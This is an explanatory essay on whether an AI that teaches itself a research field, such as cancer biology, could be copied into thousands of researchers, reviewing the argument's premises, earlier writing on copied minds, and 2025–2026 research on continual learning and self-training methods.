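# Could an AI that teaches itself a research field be copied into thousands of researchers?

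## The argument and the terms it uses

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which are programs that companies train on a very large body of text and then on practice tasks with graded answers. A trained model is a file, and whoever holds it can run it on as many computers as they can pay for. Each copy starts with everything the model learned in training. Raising and training a person, by contrast, produces only one new worker. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, estimated that it takes close to two or even three decades, depending on the job, before a child can do productive work.

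Several writers have concluded from the difference that copying an AI system could sharply speed up research, even if nobody invents a smarter one. For example, a company might build a system that knows a fair amount about everything but has no special preparation in oncology. The system reads the literature, reworks old datasets, follows a laboratory's projects, proposes experiments and sees which ones fail. After some months it does the work of a competent cancer biologist. The company then starts ten thousand copies of it, and cancer research speeds up sharply.

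Five things have to be true for this to work:

1. A system can learn a research field by itself, without people building a course of training for each skill.
2. The result works at the level of a professional researcher.
3. Copying that researcher is cheap.
4. The copies' work adds up, so that thousands of them get far more done than a few.
5. The extra research turns into results in the world, which for cancer means patients who live longer.

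A chain of premises like this is easy to overrate. For example, someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument about 33%. This calculation is a bit crude because the last three premises are matters of degree. Copying can be cheap or merely affordable, and the work of ten thousand copies can combine well or badly and still produce something useful.

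### What the system learns, and where it keeps it

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*. During training, the model predicts the next *token* (a unit of text a little shorter than a word), and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. After very many of these adjustments, the weights hold what the model has learned, including grammar, chemistry, and how to write a program.

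Running the finished model is called *inference*. Most developers freeze the weights before they release a model, so inference doesn't change them. During a job the model works from its *context*, which is the text available to it: the question, any papers someone has supplied, its own notes, and the output of programs it has run. The model can make very good use of this text, but the text doesn't change the weights, and it is gone when the session ends unless somebody saved it. Reading a paper changes a biologist slightly, but a frozen model stays the same and can use the paper in a later session only if the paper, or a note about it, is put back into its context.

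*Continual learning*, which current models lack, is the ability to keep learning after release, so that experience from one task lastingly improves later work. A *self-directed learner* would also choose what to study or practise. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe frozen models as the current paradigm in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly from Google DeepMind. They see fairly broad agreement that this paradigm needs additions, including continual learning, to reach human level.

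An *instance* is one running session of a model. Many instances can share one set of weights, which is how a single chatbot serves millions of people at once. In this argument, a *copy* is an instance that starts with the same weights and the same stored memory as another. The definition includes memory because the AI cancer researcher might keep its expertise in notes, with its weights unchanged. A new instance without those notes would have only the general model's original knowledge of oncology.

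A copy becomes a *fork* once its own experience changes its weights. After a year, ten thousand forks will have become somewhat different researchers. That is probably good for the research but awkward for the company, which has to store ten thousand sets of weights instead of one and work out how to combine what the forks have learned.

### What would count as evidence

A natural way to test the learning premise is to give a system a field that its developers did not prepare it for, leave it to work alone, and set it new problems of the same difficulty at the start and after three months. It has learned if its scores rise and stay up in later sessions, when it can use whatever notes it chose to keep. Gains don't count as learning if they are limited to skills for which people built exercises, or if they disappear when the system's context is cleared. A model that already knows oncology from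 its training data provides no evidence for or against the premise.

Someone who only wants cancer researchers may not need an AI that teaches itself. If a company can train a *specialist* (a system that knows one field well enough to work in it) by the usual laborious methods, the other four premises can still hold for that field. With self-directed learning, the argument would apply to any field, without a new engineering project for each one.

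Exam scores are weak evidence that the specialist is a researcher, because so much of research consists of choosing a question and noticing when a result is wrong. Better evidence would be whole projects with unknown outcomes, in which laboratories that followed the system's proposals got useful findings about as often as laboratories that followed a good human colleague's. If the proposals read well but mostly fail in the laboratory, the premise that the specialist is a researcher is false.

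The premise that copying is cheap is the closest to settled, since duplicating a file is trivial. But "cheap" would be the wrong word if running a copy cost more per month than a human biologist, or if there were too few chips to run more than a few hundred copies.

One could test whether the copies' work adds up by running the same research programme with ten, a hundred and a thousand copies and counting the distinct findings that hold up. A common simplification is that output grows in proportion to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers working at once and λ, the *parallel exponent*, is usually taken to be below 1. Ten thousand copies would produce ten thousand times as much as one copy if λ were 1, but a hundred times as much if it were 0.5. A value near zero would refute the premise that the copies' work adds up. Output grows more slowly than the number of copies partly because of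 the *serial share*, the part of a job that more workers cannot shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow.

The effect of the copies also depends on how many researchers the field already has, which discussions tend to leave out. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a field employs 100,000 people. Adding 10,000 copies of an average researcher raises its headcount by 10% and, at a λ of 0.5, its output by about 5%. To accelerate the field sharply, the copies have to outnumber its existing researchers, work much faster than they do, or match the best of them.

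The final premise is much harder to satisfy in some fields than in others. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems had by late 2026 produced a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers. In mathematics a correct proof is the result, but a promising cancer compound still has to be tested in animals, then in patients, and then approved by regulators. A rise in the number of working treatments per year would show that the premise holds for cancer research, but that rise would come several years later.

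### The exchange between Sutskever and Patel

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel put a broad version of the argument to Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever had begun by criticizing the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which people usually take to mean a system that can do every job when it arrives. He pointed out that humans don't meet that standard, because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns on the job. He suggested that the system to build might resemble a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows very little and is sent out to become a programmer or a doctor. Releasing such a system would include a period of trial and error.

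Patel saw two ways this could lead to superintelligence. The learner might become very good at machine-learning research and improve its own algorithm. Even if it never did, instances of one model could learn different jobs across the economy, and the model could combine what they learned. The result would be a single model that can do every job. Patel called that functionally superintelligent because humans can't merge their minds.

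Patel's version requires more than the cancer example, because the lessons of very different jobs must be merged into one model without interfering with each other. The cancer company needs only one specialist and a lot of hardware. If merging turns out to be hard, Patel's conclusion fails, but the cancer company still has ten thousand copies of its researcher as it was on the day of copying.

Sutskever neither endorsed nor rejected the merging step. Patel had asked whether to expect an intelligence explosion from broad deployment, and Sutskever answered about economic growth. He thought very rapid growth was possible and that its speed was hard to predict. A very efficient worker would speed growth up, but the world is big and its parts move at their own pace. Regulation might also hold deployment back, so that countries with friendlier rules would grow faster.

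Sutskever was more sceptical later. He expected companies to specialize. One might use a great deal of compute and experience to become very good at litigation, for example, and its rivals would prefer not to repeat the effort. Patel objected that whichever company had the learner first could simply assign an instance to learn each job. Sutskever called that a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way. His intuition carries some weight because of his record, but he offered little support for it beyond remarking that theory and practice differ in practice.

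Patel asked Sutskever what would be gained by running a million Sutskevers on a server. Sutskever didn't know, but he expected diminishing returns and doubted how much "literal copies of me" would add, because a research effort needs people who think differently. This challenges the premise that the copies' contributions add up. The objection is weaker against forks, which do come to differ, though nobody knows how far they would diverge from a common start.

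The system described here did not exist. Sutskever forecast that a machine that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and he thought the methods then in use would make some progress and then stall. The problem, in his view, was that models generalize far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competition programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it, but then has a less distinguished career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well. If he is right, the hard part of the cancer argument is building a system that learns as well as a person, well before anyone copies it.

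### Earlier versions, with brains instead of models

The idea is much older than language models. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to model small units of the brain, scan a whole brain, and run the model on a computer. The resulting "upload" would behave like the original person. Hanson thought the most dramatic consequences would come from copying uploads. A copy would not need to be raised or professionally trained, so it could start work at once. It would become less like the original as the two had different experiences.

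Hanson's example was a contract lawyer. Suppose she is willing to be copied as long as each copy can earn a tolerable living. Copies multiply until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest level that she, or some other upload like her, will accept. Many of the old lawyers lose their jobs even though there are more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of whom are copies of her. Hanson also considered trades that no upload yet knows. Someone would pay for a copy to learn the trade, then recover the cost across all the later copies, much as a software company recovers the cost of writing a program. Years later, the publicity for his book *The Age of Em* summarized the scheme as training an emulation for some job and copying it a million times.

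Hanson also saw the weak point, which is that a large family of copies would think too much alike. That could put them at a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity. Uniformity might even help in contract law, since clients would know what they were getting, but cancer research looks much more like the creative trades.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how an employer could let an emulation learn the background to a task, save a snapshot while it is fresh and at its best, and start a new copy from that snapshot for each short subtask. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on work that takes under an hour. He expected more from experiments on teaching. The employer could try different methods on thousands or millions of copies, test them all, and keep the best performer as the template for the next generation.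 This scheme deletes the other copies, so it depends on emulations that are willing to be deleted. That is less of a practical obstacle for an AI stored as a file of weights.

Writing about artificial minds in general, Bostrom noted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that once the first such mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. He added that it might be more efficient to put all the hardware into one large intellect than to split it among many, a qualification that later versions of the argument often leave out. At that point he did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, because it is too loosely integrated to be one intellect. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he allowed for a "collective superintelligence" built from smaller intellects. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the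 relevant chapter, such a collective is especially good at problems that split into parts, and it improves with more members or better organization.

The guide also contrasts a collective with a single fast mind. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only slightly sooner than one would. In the discussion underneath, one reader reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organized. Another, who had done some of the early experiments on graphene, replied that the easy experiments had already been done. These are forum comments, and the first reader gave no data for the decline. Copied researchers might get around bad organization, but they would still face the harder experiments.

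Karnofsky made a version of this argument in *The Duplicator*, a 2021 essay about a machine that copies adults in their current mental state. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could pursue every experiment that the original has no time for. Others could go into physics, chemistry or computer science, though they would have to learn the new field first. Karnofsky argued that the copies' ideas would raise economic output, which would pay for more copies, who would have more ideas. He thought the world economy, which now takes a few decades to double, might then double every year or even every month. A footnote adds that this requires the number of people to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* he extended the argument to simulated people.

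These writers all imagine copying a fully developed human mind. An emulated biologist can already do biology and learn from experience, so the first two premises hold from the start. Neither premise can be assumed for an AI system. But companies copy AI models every day, while nobody knows how to scan a working brain into a computer.

### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues give the most systematic recent account of what software can do that brains cannot. They list six advantages, all of which grow with computing power. The right-hand column below shows how each one applies to the cancer example.

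| Advantage | What it amounts to | For copied cancer researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current models take in several books in seconds | New papers take no time to read; a mouse experiment takes as long as ever |
| Internal processing speed | More compute buys faster thinking, or more lines of thought at once | An alternative to running more copies on the same hardware |
| Working memory and memorization | Far more material in view, and far more of it retained | One researcher can hold the literature of several subfields |
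| Substrate independence | A system can move to another computer, perhaps even while running | Work can go wherever there is spare hardware |
| Lossless replication | A copy includes the memory state as well as the code, and its owner can halt it, back it up and resume it | Each copy starts with everything the first one learned |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Instances can pass on full records of what they did, and similar ones can pool the learning signal itself | A lesson from one failed experiment could reach all the others |

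The whole argument depends on lossless replication. Genewein and colleagues describe something very close to the cancer example: replaying many lifetimes of experience to fine-tune a specialist, starting as many instances of it as demand requires, and later halting them without permanently losing anything.

Sharing experience is harder than sharing files. Instances with matching weights can average their *gradient updates*, the lists of small weight changes computed from each one's experience. Once copies have diverged a long way, the same update may no longer have the same effect on each. Instances can also learn from records of what another instance did, but Genewein and colleagues warn that watching another's decisions can be insufficient for learning to make them, because the record doesn't always show what caused what. They also note that analog computation, such as the brain's, could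 in principle use less energy than digital computation, and that a digital system has to convert signals whenever it interacts with the physical world.

Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances does not make any one of them more intelligent, but it might be enough to staff large organizations that are collectively much more capable. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running far faster than a person, would be superintelligence. They consider it an open research question whether a group of near-identical models gains anything beyond parallel effort, which is also what Sutskever doubts about copies of himself.

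To meet their threshold for superintelligence, a system must, in virtually all domains, outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. It must also do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Ten thousand cancer biologists fall well short of that because they are a large workforce in only one field, which is all the cancer argument was meant to establish.

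### How this differs from recursive self-improvement

Much of the writing on fast AI progress concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which are then better at designing the next ones. Genewein and colleagues treat this and large groups of agents as separate routes to superintelligence. Bostrom in 2003 and Sotala in 2012 also listed copying separately from self-improvement.

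In the copying argument, the AI's design stays fixed while the number of copies grows. Suppose, as an illustration, that the copies triple the output of cancer research this year. With the same hardware and model, output next year would still be triple the old level. Under recursive self-improvement the multiplier would grow, because next year's researchers would be better than this year's. Standard doubts about an intelligence explosion, such as that AI research keeps getting harder, therefore mostly don't apply to the copying argument. Likewise, some objections to the copying argument may not apply to recursive self-improvement. For example, a new design might solve the problem of copies that all think alike, but the copying argument has to hold without one.

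The boundary is clear only if self-improvement means improving the AI's design, and it blurs under a broader definition. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms of self-improvement. The first, which is what most people have in mind, works through code and hardware designs. The second works through reusable products such as papers, proofs, software tools and notes, which save later systems effort or go into their training. The third is division of labour, when specialization frees up resources that the group then reinvests. Cancer researchers who write up their findings for one another already do a little of the second, and Karnofsky's loop, in which output pays for more copies, compounds in a somewhat similar way.

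It also breaks down when the field is AI research. Ten thousand copies of a machine learning specialist produce better learning algorithms instead of the cancer specialist's drug candidates, and those algorithms go into the specialist's successor. This was the first of the two possibilities Patel described. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that systems no better than humans at AI research would still speed it up by being numerous and fast, until they reached other limits, such as waiting for ever larger experiments to finish.

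## Getting one system to learn a research field by itself

A company that wants its general model to learn to do cancer biology could try four approaches. It could have the model keep notes and reread them, update the model's weights from the model's experience, have the model practise on problems it sets for itself, or use other AI systems to build whatever training the model lacks. These approaches combine easily, and a serious attempt would probably use all of them. Nobody has yet shown a model that enters an unfamiliar research field and works competently in it a few months later. But parts of the process work in small experiments, which also make it fairly clear how each approach fails.

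### Notes and long context

The simplest approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. Suppose the model spends a day on a laboratory's data. Before the session ends, it writes a short list of points to include in the context of every later session, such as a warning that one antibody also stains dead cells. It also writes a longer document that later sessions can search.

Developers already use many versions of this. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on AI memory, lists retrieval systems that fetch relevant passages, profiles that summarize a user's past conversations, instruction files for coding agents, and *compaction*, which shortens hours of work to a few thousand tokens when the context fills up. A newer method, Context-Folding, trains the model to manage some of its own context. The model branches off to do a subtask and keeps only a summary of it, so it needs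 about a tenth as much active context.

Notes help because models can learn a lot from the text they are given, an ability called *in-context learning*. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking a model questions about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. Without Wikipedia articles about the disasters, the model answered none of the questions correctly. With the right article in its context, it got every detail right in 91% of its answers. A real system would do somewhat worse because its search would sometimes fetch the wrong article.

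In-context learning works less well for several subjects in a row. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their training data, and had them translate phrases into English. In-context learning worked when the models studied one language, but when they studied both in sequence, their scores fell most of the way back to where they had started. The leading models of late 2026 would probably manage two languages better, but a research field contains far more material.

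Notes also pile up. A model that added 5,000 tokens of essential notes a day would fill half of a million-token context in 100 days. It could move most of them to a searchable archive, but then it would find them only if it searched for the right things. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with the founders of the start-up Engram, Dan Biderman predicts that people will soon generate tens of millions of tokens a day, which would be expensive to reread and confusing for the model. Engram sells an alternative to notes, so he has a reason to stress their drawbacks.

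### Whether good notes would be enough

Patel thinks written notes wouldn't be enough. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an essay from mid-2026 or later, he imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned, and leaves. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes, tries, and adds to them. Patel argues that this could go on forever without producing a text that lets a beginner play well at the first attempt, and that at some point the experience has to go into somebody's brain. He expects the same to be true of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

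Patel's other example, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel objects that a macrophage's appearance depends on how the laboratory prepares its slides, so another laboratory would need another training run, and so would the next small task in the same laboratory. In his view, people are valuable because they pick up hundreds of such tasks without anyone building a training course for each.

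The macrophage example seems to be stronger evidence against custom training than against notes. A model that can read images could keep forty labelled dots from this laboratory in its context and compare new ones with them. This might work badly, but someone could try it in an afternoon without engineers.

The saxophone is a better argument against notes, because nobody can put the skill into words. But it somewhat understates how much notes could help a frontier model, which is more like an accomplished clarinettist picking up a saxophone than a beginner, and a clarinettist could learn a lot from a page of good advice. The *Continual Learning Overhang* essay makes the related point that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. If so, notes might be enough for a field close to what the model knows but fail for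 one that needs unfamiliar concepts.

Several people expect models to achieve a lot with notes and long context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from about January 2026, quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. It also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks models could transform the world without continual learning. That weaker claim does little to support the cancer argument, since the model still has to become a specialist somehow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, suggests how Lambert could be right in a comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Practice on a sufficiently wide range of tasks might teach models to act in the world, much as reading the internet taught them common sense. The resulting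 agents would be able to enter a new situation and work it out as they go, writing notes to themselves.

This dispute is mostly about how much of a cancer biologist's expertise anyone can write down. Probably a lot of it can be recorded, such as which cell lines are contaminated, which tests give false positives, and why last year's project failed. The sense that a result looks wrong is harder to record. One could test this by giving a fresh instance three months of its predecessor's notes, training a second instance on the same three months of experience, and setting both of them new problems. Nobody seems to have done this in a real research field, but there is a small version of the comparison for plain facts. The model that Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the disaster articles got 89% of its answers fully right from memory, compared with 91% for a model that was given the right article.

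### Changing the weights

The obvious way to put experience into the weights is *fine-tuning*. Developers collect examples of good work and adjust the weights until the model is likely to produce something similar. The best-known failure of fine-tuning is *catastrophic forgetting*, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines as losing proficiency on old tasks when learning new ones. A network's knowledge is spread across its weights, so an adjustment that makes it better at oncology can make it worse at statistics. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Transformer*, and it still happens in large models.

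Companies can limit the damage by mixing old material into the new, or by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, a method called LoRA. Transformer compares an add-on to a sticky note in a cookbook. Sticky notes work for small changes, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a way to make a model forget less. Their method, *self-distillation*, uses the same model as both teacher and student:

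1. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer to it.
2. The student sees only the question and writes its own answer.
3. A program compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each token of the student's answer.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

In symbols, if *x* is the question and *c* the expert's answer, training reduces the divergence D(π(·|*x*) ‖ π(·|*x*, *c*)), where π gives the model's probabilities for what to write and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The method probably preserves old skills because the teacher is the same model with a hint, so its output is never very unlike what the student would write anyway. In one test, the teacher was about half as far from the original model as an ordinarily fine-tuned model.

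The researchers then taught a model three skills in sequence: answering chemistry questions, using software tools, and clinical reasoning. The model kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it began to lose each skill once training moved on to the next. On the disaster facts, self-distillation scored 89%, compared with 80% for fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% for training on the raw articles.

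They also trained an open reasoning model on medical questions that came with answers but no reasoning. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, apparently because the short answers trained it to reason less. Self-distillation instead raised its accuracy to 43.7%. Many medical records give a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, so this difference could matter a good deal to a company with a hospital archive. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that, on coding problems, a related method caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers.

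Self-distillation took about two and a half times as much computation as fine-tuning and still caused some forgetting. It also did worse than fine-tuning in a small model, which was too weak at in-context learning to be a useful teacher. The biggest problem for the cancer argument is that the method needs an expert's answer to every practice question. A model trained this way can catch up with a field, but it isn't choosing what to learn, and no expert has the answer to an open research question.

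Other researchers let some weights change while the model is running, which is one form of *test-time training*. Titans, a Google design from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger model. The memory network stores surprising input by slightly adjusting its own weights, and older contents gradually fade. The *Continual Learning Overhang* essay reports that a version fine-tuned for the task stayed above 90% accuracy on a test that scatters facts through a million tokens of text. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

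Behrouz and colleagues extend this line of work with a schedule they call sleep. While the model is awake, it holds new information in weights that change quickly. During sleep, it takes in little or nothing new. It activates some spare weights and trains them to reproduce what the fast ones hold, which leaves older knowledge mostly undisturbed. Then it "dreams" by writing its own practice material and training on it. On the two-language test, the version with the most stages of consolidation nearly matched its single-language scores. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages.

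Dreaming seems to account for much of the improvement. In another test, a model studied 200 passages and then answered questions without them. It got 46.2% right with the full method and 36.2% without dreaming. An ordinarily fine-tuned model got 32.0%, about the same as a model that had never seen the passages. These gains are real, but a model that misses more than half the questions on passages it has studied is not ready to do research. The method also solved 80% of a set of abstract puzzles, against 10% for an earlier kind of test-time training, but this result is weaker than it looks because there were only eight test puzzles and the researchers had filtered out those that were unsolvable under standard settings.

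Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design behind this work probably just made models forget a little less. He said that people still feed these systems neatly packaged data. A human-level learner would have to gather its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and fit what it learns into what it already knows. Dreaming, which came later, does a little of the data gathering, but people still mostly handle the other two tasks.

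In the most literal kind of self-teaching, a model edits its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and up to 20 chances to run itself. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to reason about which weights to change. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The two middle-sized models in the same family made edits that broke them, and the smallest made no edit, so the ability may grow with size.

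The 27-billion-parameter model probably didn't learn any mathematics. Many of its failures were answers that ran out of space, including one that repeated the same sentence 549 times, and the edits made such failures rarer. The gains also don't accumulate, because each session starts from the original weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five.

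A bigger model can do more to a small one. The same article describes work at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. This was also a repair of a known bug. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who did not take part, says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra could probably do this only because its training covered earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

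### Practice on problems the model sets itself

A model that sets its own problems doesn't need an expert's answers, as long as something else can check its work. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which a computer checks the model's work by running Python programs.

The model first proposes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the correct output. The model then solves a puzzle with one piece missing, which may mean predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that fits some examples. The computer checks the answer by running code again. Both proposing and solving earn rewards, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned them.

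The reward for proposing is designed to keep the problems useful. If *s* is the share of attempts in which the model solves a problem, the proposer earns 1 − *s*, but it earns nothing if the model always or never solves the problem. For example, the proposer earns 0.9 for a problem that the model solves one time in ten and 0.5 for one that it solves half the time. The proposer therefore learns to set problems that the model can only just solve, and these get harder as the model improves.

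After training this way, a coding model with 7 billion weights improved its average on standard coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6 and on maths tests from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Its combined score was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected, which had used 57,000 of them. Larger models gained more. The combined score rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

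Zhao and colleagues' description of this as learning with zero data applies only to the extra training. The original models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code. The system is also less self-directed than it sounds. In a separate test on a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the combined score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training the model only to solve problems, not to propose them, still raised it to 45.4, so learning what to practise added only 1.4 of the 7 points.

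The main obstacle to using this method in cancer research is the verifier. Zhao and colleagues allowed only programs that give the same output every time, because random results are hard to grade. In a cancer laboratory, almost every result is partly random and slow to arrive. Each training step used 384 responses, and the larger models were still improving after 200 steps, or about 77,000 responses. A computer can grade that many short programs quickly, but no laboratory could run 77,000 mouse experiments to train an AI.

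Some parts of the job are easy to check automatically. The model could practise writing statistical code, or predicting the results of experiments published after its training data ended. It might get very good at these and still be bad at choosing experiments. It would also learn the mistakes in the published literature if it practised against it. Jessy Lin, Engram's other founder, told Sequoia Capital that many real tasks are too ambiguous for this kind of training because it is hard to say what makes a result good. Choosing a research question is surely one of these tasks.

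### AI systems that build the missing training

Kokotajlo accepts that current models need far more practice than people do, perhaps 1,000 times as much. But he replies to Patel that one should consider a whole organization of AI agents instead of a single model. By studying records of their own work and talking to customers, the agents would notice that they lack some skill. They would then build practice tasks and graders for that skill, train on them, and update the model, work that would take thousands of human engineers. With tens of thousands of copies gathering data, the organization could learn a new job faster than a person, even though it needs many more examples.

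Pooling examples across copies works well for some jobs. Suppose a person needs 200 examples to learn to review a certain kind of contract and the model needs 200,000. If 10,000 copies each collect 20 examples, the model has enough by the time the person has seen 20. But if each example is a drug test in mice that takes six months, no organization could collect 200,000 of them. Clinical trials are similarly hard to run in large numbers. Kokotajlo makes an exception for skills of this kind, such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars.

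The proposal also changes the order of the cancer argument, because it needs thousands of copies working in the field before the specialist exists. Somebody therefore has to employ ten thousand copies that are still learning and may not do useful work. A large AI company may be able to afford this, but the learning premise then depends on cheap copying.

If Kokotajlo's pipeline worked, it would weaken Patel's argument from how AI companies behave. Patel points out that they spend billions of dollars on experts who write practice tasks for software such as browsers and spreadsheets. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, so the spending suggests that they aren't. The pipeline is a third possibility, in which models still need special practice but AI systems prepare it.

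Researchers at Georgia Tech have tested one part of such a pipeline. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported in November 2026 that they invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, so that no model could already know the facts. Their method, Synapse, has one language model write news articles, questions, and good and bad answers about these events, then trains another model on them. Llama 3.1 reached 73.67% accuracy with Synapse and 63.32% with one of the best alternative methods. Gemma 3 reached 79.07% and 53.73%. Synapse's advantage was largest on questions that required connecting several events, but ordinary lookup remained better for exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed. People invented the events and designed the procedure, and the AI only wrote the course material.

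According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory sells a platform that collects feedback on an open model's work and automatically retrains the model on it. Its customers include Nvidia and Harvey, a legal AI company. The founders insist on keeping people in control of the training, partly for safety.

### Sutton and Javed: learning must never stop

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think most of this is the wrong approach. They founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate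 the world, and it does best to fit that approximation to the part it is dealing with now. When its situation changes, it has to learn again. Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system that stops learning when it is released.

They think training on synthetic data is a mistake for the same reason. Javed asks who would produce the data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. In his example, a company wants a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat. Somebody who understands the problem would have to work out what to simulate, whereas a drone that could learn from experience would learn by flying. Kokotajlo would answer that AI agents could replace the engineers. But the agents would also have to judge which simulated experience resembles the real thing, and in cancer biology people often get that wrong.

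Sutton's position looks too strong for mathematics, where models with frozen weights have produced new proofs. It is more convincing for a laboratory, where cells, equipment and methods keep changing. An AI cancer specialist would start going out of date the day the company copied it. Sutton accepts copying, though. He expects people to copy digital agents instead of training each from scratch, and he wants the copies to keep learning, which would make them forks in the terms of the cancer argument.

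A system that never stops learning has to avoid not only forgetting but also *loss of plasticity*, in which long training makes a network worse at learning anything new. Sutton thinks this happens because the random weights a network starts with give training a variety of material to work with, and training gradually uses up that variety. *Continual backprop*, an algorithm that Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps adding new units with random weights. Ordinary training then determines which of them are useful.

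Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His cure gives each weight its own learning speed, which the system adjusts as it learns. Most weights would change very slowly, so a new example would not damage what they store. He hopes to combine this with continual backprop in the next couple of years. Javed doubts that anyone could add these algorithms to an existing model, because a model has to learn how to learn from the start of its training. Nobody will know whether the cure works for a large language model until somebody trains one from scratch with it. The sleep method uses the related idea of storing new knowledge in fresh weights, and has had some success at a small scale.

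Javed also explains why learning from one job is harder than learning from many. The coding company Cursor already updates its autocomplete model from its users' behaviour, which he counts as continual learning. But each update pools data from a very large number of people, which protects the model from the harm a single example can do. A model that follows one laboratory's projects has only one stream of experience. Javed says that, with current methods, naive updates from a single stream destroy what the model already knew.

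### Forecasts, and what companies had released by December 2026

In late 2025, informed people's forecasts of when AI would learn as people do differed by more than a decade. Transformer collected several of these forecasts, and Sutskever and Patel gave others in the interview and essay described earlier.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, August 2025 | Continual learning may be less difficult than it seems | Too vague to score |
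| Ilya Sutskever, November 2025 | A machine that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away | Open until at least 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, December 2025 | In 2026 laboratories will probably release something that they call continual learning | Partly right |
| Dwarkesh Patel, December 2025 | Continual learning at the human level may take another 5 to 10 years | Open |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher, by January 2026 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | No public sign of it |
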